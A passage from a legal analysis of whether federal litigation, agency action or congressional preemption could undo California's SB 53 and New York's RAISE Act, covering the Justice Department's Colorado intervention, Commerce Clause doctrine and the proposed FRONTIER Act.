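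Commerce did not publish the review on time. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) on June 22 that it still had not been published. Some websites give March 11 as the release date, but Jung's later account contradicts them. No confirmed federal list therefore names SB 53 or RAISE. The task force doesn't have to wait for one, because the order lets it challenge any state AI law that conflicts with federal policy.

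In the March 20 framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." The framework is a recommendation, so it has no effect on state law. Jung took it as a sign that the administration had shifted its attention from the courts to Congress.

### The White House's letter about Utah

The clearest evidence of the administration's view of laws like SB 53 is a letter about a Utah bill, HB 286. The bill had the same computing threshold as SB 53 and a nearly identical revenue threshold for its heaviest duties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue them. Unlike SB 53, it would also have required a child protection plan for popular chatbots.

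In a one-page letter on February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered "unfixable". The letter gave no legal reasons, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it did not become law. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

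The letter to Utah shows that the White House disliked a bill with most of SB 53's duties, but not that the Justice Department considers those duties unconstitutional. SB 53 was already in force when the White House sent the letter, and the department has had most of a year since then to sue California over it.

### The Colorado intervention

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued in federal court to block the Colorado AI Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring. The Justice Department intervened (joined as a party) on April 24, making the suit the task force's first AI case.

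The department based its claim on the Equal Protection Clause and left the free-speech claim to xAI. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department argued that the act forced developers to discriminate by making them prevent unequal outcomes among demographic groups, and that it allowed discrimination intended to promote diversity. The department also argued that the act endangered the country's lead in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the department's public statement accusing Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

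The Justice Department may have had a practical reason for choosing an equal protection claim over a free speech claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general intervene in private suits alleging that a state denied equal protection because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. No similar statute lets the attorney general intervene in free speech suits.

On the day the department intervened, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI to pause enforcement of the state's AI act. *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* (Cole) reports that Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved the pause within hours and suspended the case's deadlines. Jung dates the order three days later and counts the result as a win for the task force. The department did get what it wanted, but the judge was approving an agreement and did not rule that the act was unconstitutional.

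Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14, before any court ruled on xAI's or the department's claims, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The replacement relies on notices and drops many of the original testing requirements. The case therefore produced no precedent on equal protection or compelled speech.

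The equal-protection theory would be almost useless against SB 53 or RAISE, because neither law requires a developer to treat demographic groups differently or to equalize outcomes between them. A state could still soften its law when a company and the federal government sue together. Cooper and colleagues thought the intervention could encourage challenges to other state AI laws. But Colorado had already postponed its act before xAI sued, which suggests that its officials already had doubts about it. California and New York seem much less likely to soften their laws. New York has just created an enforcement unit for RAISE, and lawmakers there have proposed making the act stricter.

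### The Oregon case and the government's own disclosure rules

The department will probably have to take a position on compelled business disclosures in *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the drug industry's challenge to Oregon's price-reporting law. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law and refused in October 2025 to rehear the case, and PhRMA petitioned the Supreme Court in February 2026 (Supreme Court docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day*, 2026). On June 22, the justices asked the Solicitor General whether they should take the case (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026).

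The Court makes only about a dozen such requests each term, so they are a sign of interest. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, quotes an estimate that the justices hear 70 to 75 percent of these cases. That looks much too high, since a 2009 study by David Thompson and Melanie Wachtell put the share at about a third. Morgan also works for an organization that wants the Court to strike down Oregon's law.

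It is unconfirmed whether the Solicitor General has filed a brief. The Court sets no deadline for these briefs, and the office often files a batch of them in early December.

xAI has already urged the justices to define commercial speech narrowly. Supporting that argument would cause trouble for the government's own rules. Federal agencies require companies to report their finances, label food and warn workers about dangers. In 2019, the first Trump administration made hospitals publish the prices they had negotiated with insurers. Hospitals that preferred to keep those prices private sued, and the government won in the D.C. Circuit in 2020 by relying on *Zauderer*. The same administration tried to make drug companies state list prices in television advertisements, although a court found that the health department had no authority to require it.

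The government also doesn't automatically side with drug companies. In April 2026, it urged the Supreme Court not to hear a constitutional challenge to Medicare's drug-price negotiations, according to *US Again Urges High Court To Back Drug Price Program* (Payne, 2026). That program sets prices and doesn't require companies to publish anything, so the brief is weak evidence of how the government will treat Oregon's law.

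The Justice Department seems more likely to take a compromise position than to fully endorse xAI's argument. In the 2018 case about crisis pregnancy centers, the first Trump administration opposed the notice that California required of licensed clinics but defended the one that told women a center had no medical license. In the Oregon case, the department could accept the duty to report figures and oppose the duty to explain a price increase, much as Judge Bea did in his dissent.

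That position would do little to weaken the AI laws' requirement to publish a basic transparency report, but it would help a developer attack the duty to publish conclusions about catastrophic risk, because that duty requires an explanation as well as facts. If the government instead urged the Court to leave the Ninth Circuit's decision in place, California could cite the brief as a sign that even an administration hostile to state AI laws sees no urgent problem with mandatory reports.

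The administration's wish for a national AI standard also gives the Justice Department a reason to prefer arguments about which level of government may regulate AI over arguments about whether any government may compel the disclosures. If Congress or the FCC required companies to report on AI risk, the department would have to defend that requirement against free-speech claims. A Supreme Court ruling that such reports are noncommercial speech would apply to the federal requirement as well as California's.

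The accounts of the climate case and xAI's California suit discussed earlier don't mention a brief from the United States in either case, though the dockets could contain one. It is also unconfirmed whether the July attack on Hugging Face changed the department's approach. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would get a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

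### Suing to protect a company's speech

If the department decided that SB 53 violates the First Amendment, it would first have to show that it can sue. Forcing a developer to publish a risk summary injures the developer's rights, not the federal government's. No general statute authorizes the attorney general to sue a state for violating someone's freedom of speech.

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Mattson* (1979) would be a serious obstacle to a Justice Department suit in California. The federal government had sued Montana officials over the treatment of people with intellectual disabilities in a state institution, and the court held that the government couldn't bring the case without authority from Congress. The Third Circuit ruled similarly in 1980, when the government sued Philadelphia over police abuse. Congress later authorized suits over conditions in institutions and patterns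 of police misconduct, which suggests the government needed permission. Judges in New York wouldn't have to follow either decision, but the state would certainly cite them.

The department's best support for its power to sue is *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let the government obtain an order against a railroad strike that was obstructing interstate commerce and the mail. The Biden administration relied on *Debs* in 2021 when it sued Texas over an abortion law designed to keep private plaintiffs from challenging it in federal court. A trial judge allowed the suit, but the Supreme Court dismissed the government's case without deciding whether it could sue. The federal government has a weaker reason to step in for AI companies than it had in Texas, because a large frontier developer can bring its own challenge to SB 53.

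The federal government could try to show that a disclosure law harms it directly, perhaps because its agencies buy frontier models and might pay more for them. States may not regulate the federal government or discriminate against its contractors. SB 53 and RAISE do neither, since a developer has the same duties whether it sells to the Pentagon or to a bank. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

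The easier course is to join a private suit, as the department did in Colorado. An intervenor doesn't have to show its own injury if it seeks the same relief as a plaintiff that already has standing. The department could also file a statement of interest, which is similar to an amicus brief and doesn't require standing. Either route would let it make a First Amendment argument, but only after a developer or trade group sues, and none is known to have challenged SB 53 or RAISE. A Washington Legal Foundation commentary by Jung makes a similar point about Colorado, where the department relied on xAI to start the case.

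### Interstate commerce

The department would have a better claim to standing if it argued that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, because regulating that commerce is a federal responsibility. But the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that argument harder to win on the merits.

The case concerned a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs raised in cruel confinement. California produces very little pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The pork producers who challenged the law accepted that it treated California farmers the same as everyone else, but argued that a state may not pass a law whose main practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the dormant Commerce Clause is mainly concerned with laws that favor local businesses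 over out-of-state competitors.

Challengers can still make a weaker argument under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Six justices in the pork case wanted to keep this test, although they disagreed about whether the producers had alleged a large enough burden. Gorsuch and two others doubted that judges could weigh a farmer's costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty.

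Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, has published the fullest version of the industry's case. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that the pork decision narrowed the doctrine but left it "far from dormant", and that some recent state AI proposals may violate it. Critics consider the theory weak. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the administration's plan to sue states, including on commerce grounds, was a collection of "faulty legal theories".

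The critics have the better argument about SB 53. Several of the biggest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have their headquarters in California, so a large share of the burden falls on the state's own companies, which is close to the opposite of protectionism. New York's position is slightly weaker because more of the companies it regulates are based elsewhere, but RAISE applies the same revenue threshold to all of them.

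One provision of RAISE does favor New Yorkers, by exempting academic research at colleges and universities accredited in the state. A Massachusetts university would have to comply if it trained a large enough model that operated in New York. A challenger could call this discrimination, which courts treat far more harshly than an incidental burden. The state would answer that universities doing research don't compete with OpenAI for customers. Even if a court objected, it could extend the exemption to other universities or remove it, and the developers' duties would stay in force.

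A challenger relying on *Pike* would need evidence that the laws burden interstate commerce. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But the estimate covers every kind of state AI law, and about $561 billion of it is tax revenue that the association expects from faster AI adoption. It also rests on the association's own assumptions and doesn't show a developer's cost of publishing a framework or reporting an incident.

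Those costs are probably small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. One framework can satisfy both states because they require the same ten topics, and a company that reports incidents within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. State AI laws do form a patchwork, with 131 enacted in 2025 by the association's count, but SB 53 and RAISE are among the statutes that contribute least to it.

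A challenger has stronger grounds against the duty to follow a safety framework. A developer that trains a model in Texas must follow its framework there, so the California law affects work done outside the state. Unlike RAISE, SB 53 has no clause limiting it to models used in the state. A company with no customers or staff in California could therefore argue that the state is regulating business conducted entirely elsewhere. That argument would help only a company with no real connection to California, and courts usually presume that a state legislature meant to regulate within its own borders. The developer also writes its own framework, so California doesn't decide what the developer does in Texas.

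A state would find the benefits harder to prove, as it would under intermediate scrutiny. But *Pike* requires the challenger to show that the burden is clearly excessive relative to those benefits, which is much easier for a state than having to justify its law. In the climate case, Judge Wright dismissed the business groups' commerce claim in February 2025, long before the Ninth Circuit ruled on their free-speech claim. A commerce claim against SB 53 or RAISE would probably fail just as early.

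### Preemption without a federal statute

Congress can preempt state law expressly, or by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. A state law is also preempted if a company can't comply with both state and federal law, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Federal agencies can preempt state law too, but only by using power that Congress has given them.

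An executive order directs federal officials, so the December order does not itself repeal or invalidate any state law, as Mondaq notes. Trump seems to have accepted this, since he asked for legislation and agency action. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued four days after the order that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. Butler opposes the administration on this issue, but few lawyers would dispute the point.

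An FCC disclosure standard would be the most direct threat to SB 53 and RAISE, if the agency had the power to adopt one. Congress created the FCC to regulate communications by wire and radio, and a developer's estimate of biological risk is not obviously such a communication. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* notes that an appeals court stopped the FCC in 2016 from overriding state limits on city-owned broadband networks. An even better precedent for California is *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit let the state enforce its own net-neutrality law after the FCC had given up the authority it would have needed to impose similar rules. If the FCC has no power to regulate AI models, it would have the same difficulty preempting state laws that regulate them.

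The FTC has gone further, but its proposal has hardly anything to do with disclosure. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's original act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The theory is that if a state requires a company's model to change truthful answers, it makes the company deceive its users. EPIC commented that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Policy statements generally lack the force of law, so a judge who found the FTC's view unpersuasive could ignore it.

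Neither SB 53 nor RAISE dictates a model's answers. A developer could argue that safeguards against weapons development make its model withhold true information, but the developer chooses those safeguards, and openly refusing a request isn't deceptive. Publishing an honest test result is also the opposite of the deception that the FTC is supposed to prevent.

The administration can try to penalize a state financially for its AI law without preempting the law. The order directs Commerce to deny states with "onerous" AI laws part of their money from a federal broadband program, to the extent that federal law allows. About $21 billion remained in that program in September 2026. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that Commerce said that month that states could spend some of it on new projects to connect unserved places, but had still not issued guidance on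 uses other than building networks. Venzke doubts that the administration can add conditions to grants that Congress created. A state could sue over such a condition, but the ruling would settle the funding dispute without deciding whether SB 53 is valid.

The threat does not seem to have discouraged most states. Six months after the order, they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

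### Bills that could preempt the duties

As of the beginning of December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute preempting state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In March 2026, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that would preempt conflicting state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would block state regulation of model development for three years. A group of 203 state lawmakers objected that companies would use the act to challenge state protections in court.

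The pair introduced their next bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It is much closer to SB 53 and RAISE. It would use the same computing threshold and bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

If Congress passed that version, most of the public duties in both state laws would be at risk. The safety framework, transparency report and risk summaries all concern risk transparency at least in part, and the incident reports would fall within the third area. SB 53's whistleblower rules are outside all three areas and would have a good chance of surviving. New York's registration and ownership rules might survive too, although a developer could argue that they are part of the state's system for overseeing transparency.

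A state might argue that the word "new" protects obligations already in force when Congress acts. A developer would answer that Congress had no reason to create a national standard and leave the two leading state laws in place. A court would look for a date or a definition in the final text and, if it found neither, would have to infer what Congress meant.

Trahan has since proposed a change that would reverse much of this effect. Her November 19 summary describes "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help build other models. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the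 next Congress is more likely to favor her version than the original.

A federal floor would make courts compare each duty with its federal counterpart. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, but California's 15-day deadline would be preempted. It would be harder to compare a state law that requires more disclosure but allows more redaction, since it could be either stronger or weaker than the federal one. The summary doesn't specify who would decide.

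Congress can authorize state laws that burden interstate commerce, so a federal statute could make the commerce argument irrelevant. But if the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court held that requiring a developer to publish its opinion of catastrophic risk is unconstitutional compelled speech, Congress could not restore that duty through a federal law.
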